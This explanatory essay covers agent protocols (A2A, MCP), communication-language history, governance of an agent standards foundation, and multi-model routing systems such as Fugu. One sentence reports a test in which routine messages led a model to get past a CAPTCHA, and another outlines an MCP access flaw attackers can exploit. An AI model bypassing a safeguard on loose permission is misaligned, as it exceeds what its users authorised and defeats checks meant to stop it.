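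Agents can also differ in protocol version. The client states its version in a header, and a server that finds no such header assumes version 0.3. Ghumare reproduces a sample card that lists six connections for one agent, one for each combination of three transport methods and two A2A versions. According to the second part of the guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. During such a gap, two agents that both support A2A may be unable to communicate.

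The company's client next calls `SendMessage`. A message can have several parts, which here could include a sentence asking for the refund, the booking number and amount as structured data, and the cancellation confirmation as a file. The hotel's agent can reply immediately with a message or create a *task* with an identifier that the client can use to track it.

The documents disagree about whether the client has to wait. A copy of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires `SendMessage` to return immediately. Ghumare writes that it returns only when the task ends or pauses, unless the client sets the `returnImmediately` option. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's fields, also lists that option, which supports Ghumare's account. A client built to expect an immediate return could wait for hours while a hotel clerk reviews the refund.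 Setting the option explicitly avoids this problem.

The refund task might start as `SUBMITTED`, move to `WORKING` and then pause at `INPUT_REQUIRED` because the hotel's agent needs the cancellation number. Once the client sends the number, work resumes and the task ends as `COMPLETED`. A task can also pause at `AUTH_REQUIRED` for further credentials, or end as `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`. The client can check the state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates or register a web address for notifications. The output, called an *artifact*, might be a PDF refund notice or structured data.

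A finished task accepts no more messages, so if the €180 never arrives, the company has to open a new task. It can link the new task to the old one through a shared context identifier.

Throughout the exchange, the company sees only the card, the messages, the task's states and the artifacts. The hotel chain can change its model or its refund rules without breaking its partners' software, and it can keep its fraud checks secret from people who might try to evade them. This is Parnas's information hiding between two companies instead of two modules. But Parnas's modules came with a specification that callers could rely on, and the Agent Card is a weak substitute. Google Cloud's reference calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. The card has a field for the agent's version but none for the model it runs on. A provider can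 sign the card cryptographically, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but not that the description is true.

The two protocols are less separate in practice. The hotel's agent may well use MCP to reach the chain's booking records while it works on an A2A task. An optional MCP extension lets a server return a task identifier for a long job, which the client uses to check on the job at intervals, much as in A2A. A tool on an MCP server may itself run on a model without the caller knowing.

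### One valid task, two meanings

Suppose the company's agent sends a task headed "approve refund, €180". The hotel's agent marks it `COMPLETED` and returns an artifact with the status "approved". Every message is valid under A2A. The assistant takes "approved" to mean that the money is on its way to the employee's card, so it records a pending credit of €180.

The hotel chain may use the word for a request that has passed an automatic check and is waiting for a clerk. It may issue refunds as vouchers for a later stay, or deduct a €15 fee after approval. The task state does not clarify this, because the hotel's agent can finish its task long before the chain pays any money.

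A more detailed schema would help. The chain could replace "approved" with three fixed values, "under review", "authorised" and "paid", and add fields for the method and date of payment. Software can check that a message uses one of those values, but it can't check that the hotel's staff apply them as the company expects.

Examples in the MCP specification show how much can depend on wording that software does not check. One sample tool reports that New York is at 72°F. Another has an output schema that requires the temperature to be a number but mentions Celsius only in the field's description, which validation ignores. If a server put the Fahrenheit reading of 72 in that field, the message would pass validation, and the agent receiving it would have good reason to report the temperature as 72°C.

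Agents also need a way to check what another agent is authorized to do. A2A supports several standard ways for a client to prove its identity, so the hotel can confirm that the request came from the company's assistant. But the hotel cannot tell from this whether the employee asked for a refund, or whether the assistant may accept a voucher instead of money. Beheshti and colleagues consider both protocols incomplete, calling them "scaffolds, not foundations". They want a *delegation contract* between agents that would specify which kinds of goals one agent may hand to another, how uncertain the result is, how much trust is required and how to withdraw the task.

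### KQML, FIPA-ACL and Singh's objection

Researchers tried to standardise meaning in the 1990s. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US research programme on sharing knowledge between programs. It separated what a message does from what it is about. Each message named an act, such as "ask-one", "tell" or "subscribe". Other fields named the language of the content and its *ontology*, the vocabulary that fixes what the terms mean. A hotel and its customers could in principle have used an ontology that defined "approved refund".

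FIPA-ACL, which the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents first published in 1997, had a similar message structure and gave every act a formal definition. Write B*ᵢ*φ for "agent *i* believes φ". Agent *i* may *inform* agent *j* of φ only if

B*ᵢ*φ ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ*φ ∨ Uif*ⱼ*φ).

Here Bif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* has a definite belief about whether φ is true, and Uif*ⱼ*φ means that *j* is unsure but thinks one answer more likely. In words, *i* must believe φ and must not believe that *j* already has an opinion on it. The intended effect, B*ⱼ*φ, is that *j* comes to believe φ. If φ is "the refund is approved", the hotel's agent uses the language correctly only if it believes that the refund is approved.

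Munindar Singh objected to this approach in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). Nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs or, therefore, test whether it follows the definition. An honest hotel agent and a deceitful one could send identical messages. Singh also pointed out that agents from different vendors, and even from different research projects, still could not communicate with each other, although a common language was meant to let them do so.

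Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. On this view, "approved" could commit the hotel chain to pay €180 to a particular card by a particular date. A bank statement would show whether the chain had kept that commitment, whatever the hotel's agent believed.

The objection applies more strongly to language models. Some agents of the 1990s stored their beliefs as explicit formulas that their own programmers could read, but a language model has no such list.

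Singh's objection largely does not apply to A2A, which leaves out the definitions he criticised and has no acts such as "inform" or "promise". A task state is what the remote agent reported, and both sides can keep a log of it. But `COMPLETED` does not commit the hotel to paying anybody. Companies would have to add the kind of commitments Singh wanted, possibly through an A2A *extension*, a set of additional rules that an Agent Card can declare compulsory for clients. For example, a group of hotel chains could write an extension that defines each refund status by what the hotel then owes and when.

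### Whether language models can supply the meaning

Agents may no longer need formal definitions, because language models can read ordinary descriptions. Sharma and colleagues contrast classical agents, which followed fixed rules, with new ones that can reason in natural language and handle less structured environments. When a 1990s program received a term outside its ontology, it could do little more than report the failure, and FIPA-ACL had a "not-understood" message for this purpose. A language model that reads "credit issued to folio" in a hotel's reply can probably work out that the hotel has reduced the guest's bill.

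MCP already depends on this ability, since models choose tools by reading prose descriptions, and it works well enough for heavy use. In the release announcement, the software-monitoring company Honeycomb reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe software that gives agents access to supercomputers and laboratory instruments through these protocols. A year earlier, agents reached such equipment through separate connections, many of them proprietary.

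Such figures measure use rather than understanding, since a query still counts if it answers a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also warn that fluent models make unsupported results harder to detect. The old program stopped when it met an unknown term, whereas a language model will usually produce a plausible interpretation and carry on. The hotel's agent can use the `INPUT_REQUIRED` state to ask what the company means, but only if the model detects that the request is ambiguous.

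Different models also interpret the same words differently. Yu and colleagues had Qwen models grade relevance using the same written questions, and the models differed widely in how often they agreed with human assessors. Interpreting a refund notice is a different task, but it also requires a model to apply a loosely defined term. In a system with a router, one model may interpret "approved" today and another tomorrow. If the sender and the receiver each interpret a term as intended 95% of the time, independently, both do so in only about 90% of exchanges.

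Ghumare advises developers that the example requests on an Agent Card are closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents use them to decide where to send work. A provider that wants more work therefore has a reason to make its descriptions attractive. MCP servers can similarly attach *annotations* that describe how a tool behaves, but under the MCP specification, clients must treat these as untrustworthy unless they trust the server.

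An agent can also understand a message without knowing what it authorises. In the test by Li and colleagues, routine messages led GPT-6 Astra to get past a CAPTCHA. The messages were easy to understand, but they left unclear whether "continue" included permission to do what the CAPTCHA was there to prevent.

Language models therefore close the gap best when a misunderstanding soon produces an error that they can correct, as with a badly formatted date. A misunderstood refund produces no error message, and the company may discover it only when the money doesn't arrive. The company can reduce the risk by having its agent restate the amount, card and payment date in structured fields and ask the hotel's agent to confirm each one, and by later checking the result against the bank statement. This is manageable with one hotel chain, but with a hundred the company would need terms that all of them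 use in the same way, and somebody would have to write those terms and persuade the hotels to adopt them.

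## Openness: who controls a shared interface and who depends on whom

Whoever writes the terms that many companies share gains some power over all of them. Developers usually answer this worry by calling an interface "open", a word with at least four meanings:

- *Published specification:* anyone can read the rules.
- *Neutral governance:* no single company decides how the rules change.
- *Freedom to implement:* anyone may build and sell software that follows the rules, without permission or a fee.
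- *Freedom to leave with one's data:* a customer who changes supplier can take along the records, instructions and other material that the old system used.

An interface can be open in some of these ways and closed in others. OpenAI's programming interface, the format in which developers send text to its models and get answers back, is an example. Many competitors accept requests in the same format, so a customer can switch by changing little more than a web address, a key and a model name. The Tokyo company Sakana AI sells Fugu, a system that passes work to other companies' models. The company's *Sakana Fugu* describes the system's interface as an "OpenAI-compatible API".

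US law is fairly favorable to such copying. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of part of Java's interface was fair use, though it did not decide whether copyright covers interfaces at all. But OpenAI alone decides what goes into its format. When OpenAI adds a feature, competitors must copy it or do without it, and customers who rely on the feature find it harder to switch providers.

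| | Published specification | Neutral governance | Freedom to implement | Freedom to leave with one's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Yes | Partly: a foundation hosts it, but Anthropic employees lead it | Yes | Covers connections to tools, but not an agent's memory |
| A2A | Yes | Yes, under the same foundation | Yes, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Covers messages and results, but not the other agent's records |
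| OpenAI's interface, as others copy it | Yes | No | In practice | Covers the code that sends requests, but not data stored with the supplier |

All three are weakest in the last column. The finance department's ledger server works with any agent that supports MCP, so it can stay as it is when the company changes its large model. But if the old model's supplier also stored a year of the assistant's conversations, MCP gives the company no way to retrieve them.

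### One foundation for both protocols

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, a separate body for agent software. According to Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the new body began with three projects: MCP; goose, a program from the payments company Block for running agents; and AGENTS.md, a format from OpenAI for instructions to coding agents. A2A joined them in August 2026.

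The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues for neutral governance. If one vendor owns a component, everyone who builds on it depends on that vendor's plans and release dates. A2A's backers include direct competitors, who would hesitate to rely on something a rival owns. There is some evidence that neutral governance works. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly released MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, credits the foundation with making this possible. But Nalley chairs the foundation's board, and OpenAI had adopted MCP before the foundation existed.

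The Agentic AI Foundation's largest funders have the most say in it. Its *Members* page lists eight platinum memberships at $350,000, all taken, each with a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board. The founding eight were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each platinum member also has one representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect representatives to shared seats, while universities and charities can join free but have no vote. This structure may keep the foundation neutral between Google and Anthropic, but it does less to protect other companies, such as a hotel chain, that disagree with both.

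The board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps control of its own technical direction. When MCP moved, Model Context Protocol (2025) told its users that "little changes", because the same maintainers would keep making the decisions.

The Lead Maintainers make the final decisions in MCP. Maintainers serve as individuals and not for their employers, which Model Context Protocol says is meant to prevent capture by any single organisation. But both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced Delimarsky's promotion in April. Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the Model Context Protocol governance rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve them.

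Dissatisfied companies could copy the MCP specification and develop it under another name, which gives the maintainers a reason to listen to them. The threat is weak, though, because the copy would start with almost none of the servers and agents that make MCP worth using.

The US government has so far supported this work without taking it over. In February 2026 NIST, the federal standards body, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It aims to support industry-written standards and open protocols maintained by developers, and to research the security and identity of agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies, and the initiative lets outsiders comment on agent standards but gives them no vote on MCP or A2A.

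### Backers and users

Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits and 10,000 active servers. Neither figure is a count of users, because a company's build system may download the same kit every time an engineer tests a change, and the foundation's announcement from the same day describes the servers as "published", which does not mean that anyone uses them. The list of products that can act as clients, which includes ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, is firmer evidence of adoption. A finance department that builds one ledger server can therefore reach most of the agents its colleagues are likely to use.

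The foundation says more than 150 organisations back A2A, and the Linux Foundation says the project has more than 22,000 stars on GitHub, which programmers use to bookmark projects. The foundation also names some deployments. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to Celia and to other phone makers' assistants, so that users can start a call by asking an assistant. These deployments could become very large, but the foundation gives no traffic figures for them.

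Backing a protocol takes much less effort than using it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 20 of 30 deployed agents supported MCP and only six supported A2A. According to a caption in Rijo's article, A2A is used less than its publicity suggests, by "only 5 of 22 AI firms". The caption doesn't name the firms or define use, so the index is better evidence, although the proportions are close (23% in the caption and 20% in the index). Rijo also reports that the reference agents from IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, use MCP as the main route and A2A for conversational queries.

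The gap probably exists because a company benefits from MCP as soon as it connects an agent to its own database, but benefits from A2A only when another team or company runs an agent worth calling. That could change quickly if hotel chains, banks and airlines all put agents online.

Neither set of figures can show that use has grown as fast as the foundation's membership. The founding announcement lists 49 members, though the foundation told Axios, for *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), that it had started with fewer than 40. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) gives 247 in August 2026. Of the latest 57, 21 are associates, who have no vote.

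New protocols also keep appearing. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least half a dozen others and quotes an analyst who calls the situation a "land grab". The newest, Agentic Resource Discovery, has authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face and covers how agents find services. A2A has Agent Cards for this purpose, but no standard interface for the registries that list them. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how services are found also influences which ones are easy to find. For example, a hotel-booking assistant could use open protocols throughout and still find only the chains that a directory's owner lists first.

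### The Interoperable Context letter

Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies "want the whole stack to be open". The foundation's stack covers instructions, software for running agents, connections to tools, traffic control and messages between agents. It doesn't include models or a standard for exporting what an agent has learned about its user.

Interoperable Context, a letter published in December 2026, addresses part of that second gap. Its signatories want customers to be able to reuse their "context" with any agent they choose. The context they list includes knowledge bases that several agents share, plugins, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task), general instructions, and documents that one agent creates and another can use. They commit to adopting existing standards for these, including MCP, and to developing new ones together. The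 letter sets no deadlines and no test of whether a company has met its commitments.

The letter also makes a large exception. It says users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories, personalisation and "other internal states" to stay private within an agent or its host platform. Yet it opens by describing context as people's habits, preferences and ways of working. An agent that has learned these from months of use will usually keep them in the memories and histories that the signatories exempt.

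The expense assistant's travel policy and its instructions for reading receipts would be portable. But suppose the assistant has also learned that one manager always wants hotel bills split by night. If that preference is stored in the supplier's memory feature, the company may have to teach it again to the next supplier's assistant. Privacy is a good reason not to give such records to other companies without asking, but a poor reason to withhold them from the customer they describe. The letter doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

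The four companies listed on the page are OpenAI, Notion, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anthropic, which created MCP, and Google, which created A2A, are absent, as are Amazon and Meta. Only two of the foundation's eight founding platinum members, OpenAI and Microsoft, are listed. A company's absence doesn't show that it objects, since the letter is new and still open to others. But a customer moving between ChatGPT and Claude or Gemini would need both services to support the same formats.

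### Whether open interfaces end dependence on one supplier

People often claim that open interfaces prevent lock-in. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), for example, says engineers can build multi-agent systems "without platform lock-in". The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 shows the limits of this claim. After the US government's export-control order of 12 June, no customer could use either model until 1 July.

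MCP kept working throughout those 19 days, which helped some customers. A company whose ledger was already an MCP server could connect a different model to it without rewriting the server. But an open interface doesn't give anyone a right to the model behind it. The company still needed a good enough substitute, and prompts and tests that suited the new model.

Sakana AI offers to take over this work with Fugu, which draws on a pool of models that the company describes as "entirely swappable". The company says Fugu can route around a provider that restricts access. It cites the controls on Fable and Mythos as proof of the danger and calls its approach a blueprint for "AI sovereignty". The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs* (2026) argues that the system still depends on the models in its pool. If several top providers restrict access at once, Fugu has fewer options, so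 it may add resilience without giving sovereignty.

The reply is right, and a little arithmetic shows why adding suppliers does not get round it. Suppose each of *n* suppliers becomes unavailable with probability *p* for reasons of its own, and a single event with probability *c* removes them all. The chance of having no model is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 5% and *c* is 1%, the chance is about 6% with one supplier, 1.01% with three, and still 1% with a hundred. Adding suppliers reduces the risk from *p* but not from *c*.

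For Sakana's customers, *c* includes US policy. Sakana's benchmark comparison names Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as the models underlying Fugu, and they come from three American companies, all subject to the US government. The June order covered two models from one of those companies, so a pool that included other suppliers would have kept working. A wider order might have left a customer in Tokyo with none of the three. The June order also didn't test Fugu's rerouting, because neither Fable 5 nor Mythos was in its pool before the order.

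Losing even one supplier can also reduce quality considerably. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Fugu Ultra scored 73.7, Opus 4.8 69.2, GPT-5.5 58.6 and Gemini 54.2, according to The Decoder's table. Sakana has published no score for Fugu Ultra without Opus, but the best remaining model, GPT-5.5, scored more than ten points below Opus.

Fugu's customers also become dependent on Sakana. They can leave fairly easily because Fugu copies the OpenAI format, and customers of the standard version can exclude particular models from the pool. Sakana also plans to add open models and more of its own. Open models would help most with *c*, provided customers or Sakana run them on machines they control, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. Whoever runs the models would have to pay for the hardware, and the results might be weaker.

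### One flaw in a shared interface

The opposite worry is that everybody ends up using the same open interface with the same flaw. MCP has already had a problem of this kind. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to another without sharing a password. Traditionally, a developer registers the program with the service beforehand, so the service has some idea who is requesting access. MCP lets clients and servers connect without any previous contact. Nalley, citing the MCP maintainer Paul Carleton, writes that attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. For example, a program posing as the expense assistant might ask an employee to approve its access to the ledger.

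A weakness in the procedure can affect every server that follows it, even if the server's own code is well written, whereas a mistake in one company's code affects that company's users. The official software kits create a similar risk, since thousands of servers may contain the same few lines.

Many interfaces would not necessarily be safer on average than one, but they would make it less likely that every company is exposed at once. Imagine 1,000 companies, and a 2% chance each year that any given interface turns out to have a serious flaw. The expected number of companies affected is 20 a year, whether they all share one interface or divide equally among ten. With one interface, there is a 2% chance each year that all 1,000 are exposed together. With ten, there is an 18% chance that at least one group of 100 is exposed, but almost no chance that all the companies are. Insurers, regulators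 and the people who have to repair the damage would find it much harder to handle a flaw that exposed every company at once.

Assuming an equal 2% favors the ten protocols. More people examine a popular protocol, and large companies pay engineers to fix it. Ten obscure protocols would get less attention, and the translators between them would add weaknesses of their own, as Sharma and colleagues warned. But attackers prefer a target that gives access to many systems. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for agent protocols.

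The MCP maintainers have proposed several remedies for the access problem, including trusted registries and public documents that clients use to identify themselves. Adding a remedy to the specification corrects it in one place for everyone, which is the best argument for a shared interface. But the remedy protects the expense assistant only once the finance department and the email provider have both updated their servers, and the company can update the finance department's server but not the email provider's.

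## Routing: how a system chooses among models

Shared interfaces let a company connect its assistant to models from several suppliers, but the system still has to choose a model for each request. In the expense assistant, the router makes this choice. It has to weigh the likely quality of an answer against its price, usually before any model has answered.

### The routing formula

Let *q*ⱼ(*x*) be the expected quality of model *j*'s answer to request *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *c*ⱼ be the cost of the call in dollars. Agrawal and Gupta (2025), in *LLMRank*, define the router's task as picking the model with the highest value of

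*q*ⱼ(*x*) − λ*c*ⱼ.

The number λ sets how much quality the company will give up to save a dollar. At λ = 0 the router ignores price, and at a very high λ it always picks the cheapest model. On a test set of 5,193 prompts, Agrawal and Gupta's router scored 0.843 at λ = 0, at a total cost of $5.78. At two higher values of λ, it scored 0.794 for $1.41 and 0.743 for $0.83. GPT-4, the best single model in that pool, scored 0.812 for $17.24.

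If quality is the probability of a correct answer, then 1/λ is the dollar value of a correct answer, which a company can estimate more easily than λ itself.

Suppose that 70% of an assistant's requests are easy and 30% are hard. A small model correctly answers 90% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones, and costs $0.002 per request. A large model correctly answers 95% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones, and costs $0.03 per request.

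| Rule | Accuracy, all requests | Accuracy, hard requests | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the small model | 72% | 30% | $0.0020 |
| Always the large model | 90.5% | 80% | $0.0300 |
| Perfect sorting: easy to small, hard to large | 87% | 80% | $0.0104 |
| Sorting with 20% of each kind sent the wrong way | 84.7% | 70% | $0.0126 |

Perfect sorting costs about a third as much as sending every request to the large model and loses 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. Whether the saving justifies the lost accuracy depends on λ. On an easy request, the large model adds 5 percentage points of accuracy for an extra 2.8 cents, which is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than 56 cents. On a hard request, it adds 50 points for the same 2.8 cents, so a correct answer needs to be worth only 5.6 cents. Perfect sorting is therefore the best rule when a correct answer is worth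 between 5.6 and 56 cents, or when λ is between about 1.8 and 18. If a clerk has to spend five minutes correcting each wrong expense claim, a mistake costs more than 56 cents, and the company does better sending everything to the large model without a router.

The last row of the table is closer to what a real router achieves. Its mistakes on easy requests waste money but slightly raise accuracy on those requests, from 90% to 91%. Its mistakes on hard requests cut accuracy from 80% to 70%. Average accuracy falls by only 2.3 points, so a company that watches the average could easily miss the harm to employees with crumpled receipts or disputed charges. Sorting errors also narrow the range in which routing is worthwhile. With 20% of requests missorted, the router beats both single models only if a correct answer is worth between about 8 and 30 cents.

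### Choosing once, escalating or planning

The router in this example chooses once, from the request alone. This is fast and needs only one call to a worker, but it often becomes clear how hard a request is only when a model tries it. For example, a photographed receipt may look routine until the total turns out to be illegible.

A *cascade* tries a cheap model first, checks the answer, and calls a stronger model if it looks doubtful. FrugalGPT (2023) was an early example. RouteLLM (2024) instead used a router, trained on people's preferences between answers, to choose once per query between a weak and a strong model. Later work has extended both approaches to larger pools of models.

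With the same two models, a cascade with a perfect check would send 28% of requests to the large model. It would cost $0.0104 per request, the same as perfect sorting, and get 95.5% right if the two models' mistakes are independent. It is more accurate than the large model alone because the small model sometimes succeeds where the large one would fail. If the check rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, accuracy is still 89.8%, at $0.0130 per request. A router that missorts 20% of requests costs almost the same and gets 84.7% right.

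A cascade is slower, though, because with the imperfect check, 37% of requests have to wait for two models. The first attempt must also be harmless, since a better second draft does not undo a muddled email that the small model has already sent to the hotel. A cascade therefore suits reading receipts better than sending messages. It also needs a workable check. Software can test whether the items on a receipt add up to the total, but there is no such test for whether a refund request is persuasive.

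An orchestrator can also plan a workflow over several models, deciding which model does each step, what instructions it gets and which earlier results it receives. For the refund, one model might draft the message to the hotel and another compare the draft with the cancellation email. The same formula applies, with the quality and cost of the whole workflow in place of those of one call. But because an orchestrator can vary both the steps and the wording of each instruction, there are too many options to measure in advance, so developers train orchestrators by trial and error.

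### Why many routers fail to beat one good model

Most papers on routing use their own models, questions and scoring, which makes their results hard to compare. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on one shared set of answers, collected from 33 models on questions from 21 datasets. The abstract reports over 400,000 answers, but the paper's detailed count is about 391,000. Because the answers are stored, anyone can calculate a new router's score without running the models again.

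The routers were compared with two reference points. *Best Single* sends every question to the model with the highest average score. The *Oracle* uses the actual results to pick, for each question, the cheapest model that answered correctly, if there was one. The table gives results for a pool of 13 leading models from 2025, averaged over ten datasets.

| Method | Average score | Cost relative to GPT-5 |
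|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter's commercial router | 49.7 | Not comparable |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 | 47% |
| GPT-5 for everything (Best Single) | 66.0 | 100% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | 89% |
| Avengers-Pro, at its most accurate | 68.6 | 98% |
| Oracle | 85.7 | 18% |

Several routers did worse than sending every query to GPT-5. OpenRouter's result is the most surprising because its pool of models was larger and included GPT-5. OpenRouter could not run one of the ten datasets, but that explains little of its poor result, since GPT-5 averaged 65.6 on the other nine. The best method, Avengers-Pro, beat GPT-5 by 4% in relative terms. With other settings, it matched GPT-5's accuracy and cut the cost by up to 31.7%.

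RouteLLM's success depended less on routing than its average score suggests. On four of the ten datasets, covering mathematics, science, programming and tool use, its score equals GPT-5's to the second decimal place, so it probably sent nearly all of those questions to GPT-5. Agrawal and Gupta warn that routers trained without regard to cost often collapse in this way. On the programming dataset, SWE-Bench, GPT-5 solved only 16.7% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3%. RouteLLM could not send those tasks to Claude because it chooses between only two models, and Claude was not one of them.

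The better routers perform about equally well, even though some are much simpler. Avengers, the basis of Avengers-Pro, uses an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. It sorts the training questions into 64 clusters and sends each new question to the model that did best on the nearest cluster. In a second test, with 20 small models and 15 datasets, Avengers scored 71.9 without training a neural network, while three methods that are more elaborate scored between 70.3 and 71.9. Using much weaker embedding models lowered Avengers' score by at most 1.5 points.

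Li and colleagues suspect that much of the gain comes from coarse distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code. In the same test, a rule that picks the best model for each dataset scored 73.1, slightly more than any router, which supports this view. If they are right, a company whose requests are all of one kind has less to gain. The expense assistant gets hardly any mathematics problems, so its router would have to tell difficult receipts from easy ones.

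The remaining gap to the Oracle comes largely from questions that only a few models can answer. On 410 of the test questions (11.9%), at most three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of these questions, and another leading router, EmbedLLM, did so for 23.2%. Random picking would have succeeded at most 15% of the time, so both routers did better than chance, but not by much. Adding more models brought diminishing returns even for the Oracle, and a few well-chosen models could do better than a larger random set.

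Part of the gap is probably impossible to close, because the Oracle also gets credit for lucky guesses. GPQA, one of the datasets, consists of science questions with four options. If 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, of the questions. The Oracle scored 97% on GPQA with the 20 small models, and the best of those models scored 59%. The models do differ in which questions they can answer, but no router can predict from a question which model will guess correctly. Running each model several times on each question would help separate skill from luck.

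A correct answer may also be one that the user dislikes or has to wait too long for. Li and colleagues estimate that GLM-4.6 took 32 seconds on a tool-use test and Qwen3-Thinking took 262, although their accuracy and cost were similar. In *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026), users voted between anonymous answers from models that different routers had picked. After 109 votes, one version of RouteLLM ranked first of 19 routers and another ranked 16th. Those votes are too few for a reliable ranking, but the method could eventually show whether routers that do well on benchmarks also pick models whose answers people want.

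### Scoring workers from a hidden state: Trinity and Fugu

Fugu, which Sakana AI released in June 2026, replaces hand-written routing rules with a trained language model. Of the two versions available at launch, Fugu picks one worker model for each input, and Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow that uses several.

Fugu grew out of Trinity, a system that Xu, Sun and colleagues built around a very small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (*TRINITY*, 2025). As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, to represent it. Trinity feeds one of these lists into a small extra layer, which scores every model in the pool and three possible roles. A "thinker" plans, a "worker" carries out a step and a "verifier" checks the result. Trinity adds the chosen model's answer to the conversation and repeats the process until a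 verifier accepts the answer or five turns have passed. Xu and colleagues trained fewer than 20,000 parameters in all.

Choosing a role and choosing a worker model both helped. Trinity averaged 70.4 on the four benchmarks it had trained for, compared with 67.0 without the roles and 66.0 with the roles but only GPT-5 as a worker. The small model never answers the question itself, so it only needs to recognise what kind of help the question requires.

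Trinity's router may recognise little more than a question's subject. A simple classifier could tell from the hidden states, without error, which of the four benchmarks a question came from. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason such a small layer is enough, but one would also expect this result if the router had learned coarse distinctions. Trinity's lead was small on benchmarks it had not trained for. It scored 76.8 on GPQA's hardest questions, compared with 75.3 for the best worker, and tied with Claude Sonnet 4 on a programming benchmark.

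Fugu also uses the hidden state but does not assign roles. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the extra layer gives each worker one score, and the chosen worker receives the request. Fugu makes this choice without generating text, so routing adds little delay. Sakana AI trained only the extra layer and a small set of scaling factors inside the underlying language model.

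The training had two stages. In the first, Sakana AI collected questions with checkable answers and ran every worker on each question several times. Let *r̄*ᵢⱼ be the average reward of worker *j* on question *i*. A formula called *softmax* turns these averages into target probabilities:

*p*ᵢ(*j*) = exp(*r̄*ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*r̄*ᵢₖ/τ).

The number τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. If three workers average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on a question and τ is 0.1, the targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. Training moves Fugu's probabilities towards these targets by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

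Softmax targets preserve the difference between the second worker, which is nearly as good as the first, and the third. A simpler method that labeled the first worker correct and the other two wrong would penalize Fugu equally for picking the second or the third. The repeated runs also reduce the effect of lucky guesses, which LLMRouterBench's Oracle counts in full.

Results on single questions still give little information about how a worker behaves in a long task. Sakana AI found that some models proposed good plans but were less reliable at editing files or reacting to error messages, while others did better inside a programming tool than their scores on single questions suggested. For the second stage, Sakana AI therefore built whole tasks from real sessions in programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Fugu chooses a worker at every turn and receives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds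 and 0 if it fails.

Such a reward does not reveal which of the many choices was the good one. Sakana AI dealt with this by *evolutionary search*. If θ is the current list of trained parameters, the algorithm creates a set of variants

θ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θ + σ*Dz*⁽ᵏ⁾,

where *z*⁽ᵏ⁾ is a list of random numbers, σ sets the overall size of the changes and *D* scales the change to each parameter separately. It runs every variant on tasks, ranks the variants by how often they succeed, and combines the changes in the best ones, with more weight on those that rank higher. The result becomes the new θ, and the cycle starts again. The algorithm never needs to know why a variant did well.

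Trinity provides some evidence for evolutionary search. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Xu and colleagues reached 61.5% with evolutionary search, 59.2% with training on labelled examples, 37.4% with random search and 25.3% with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. They attribute the REINFORCE result to a weak signal, because each parameter has only a tiny effect on a single yes-or-no reward and the training mostly follows noise. Their evidence for evolutionary search is strongest for cases with few parameters and a limited number of test runs.

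Neither stage's reward includes the worker's price, so Sakana AI in effect trained Fugu with λ = 0 in the routing formula. Sakana AI kept delay down by having Fugu call only one worker at a time.

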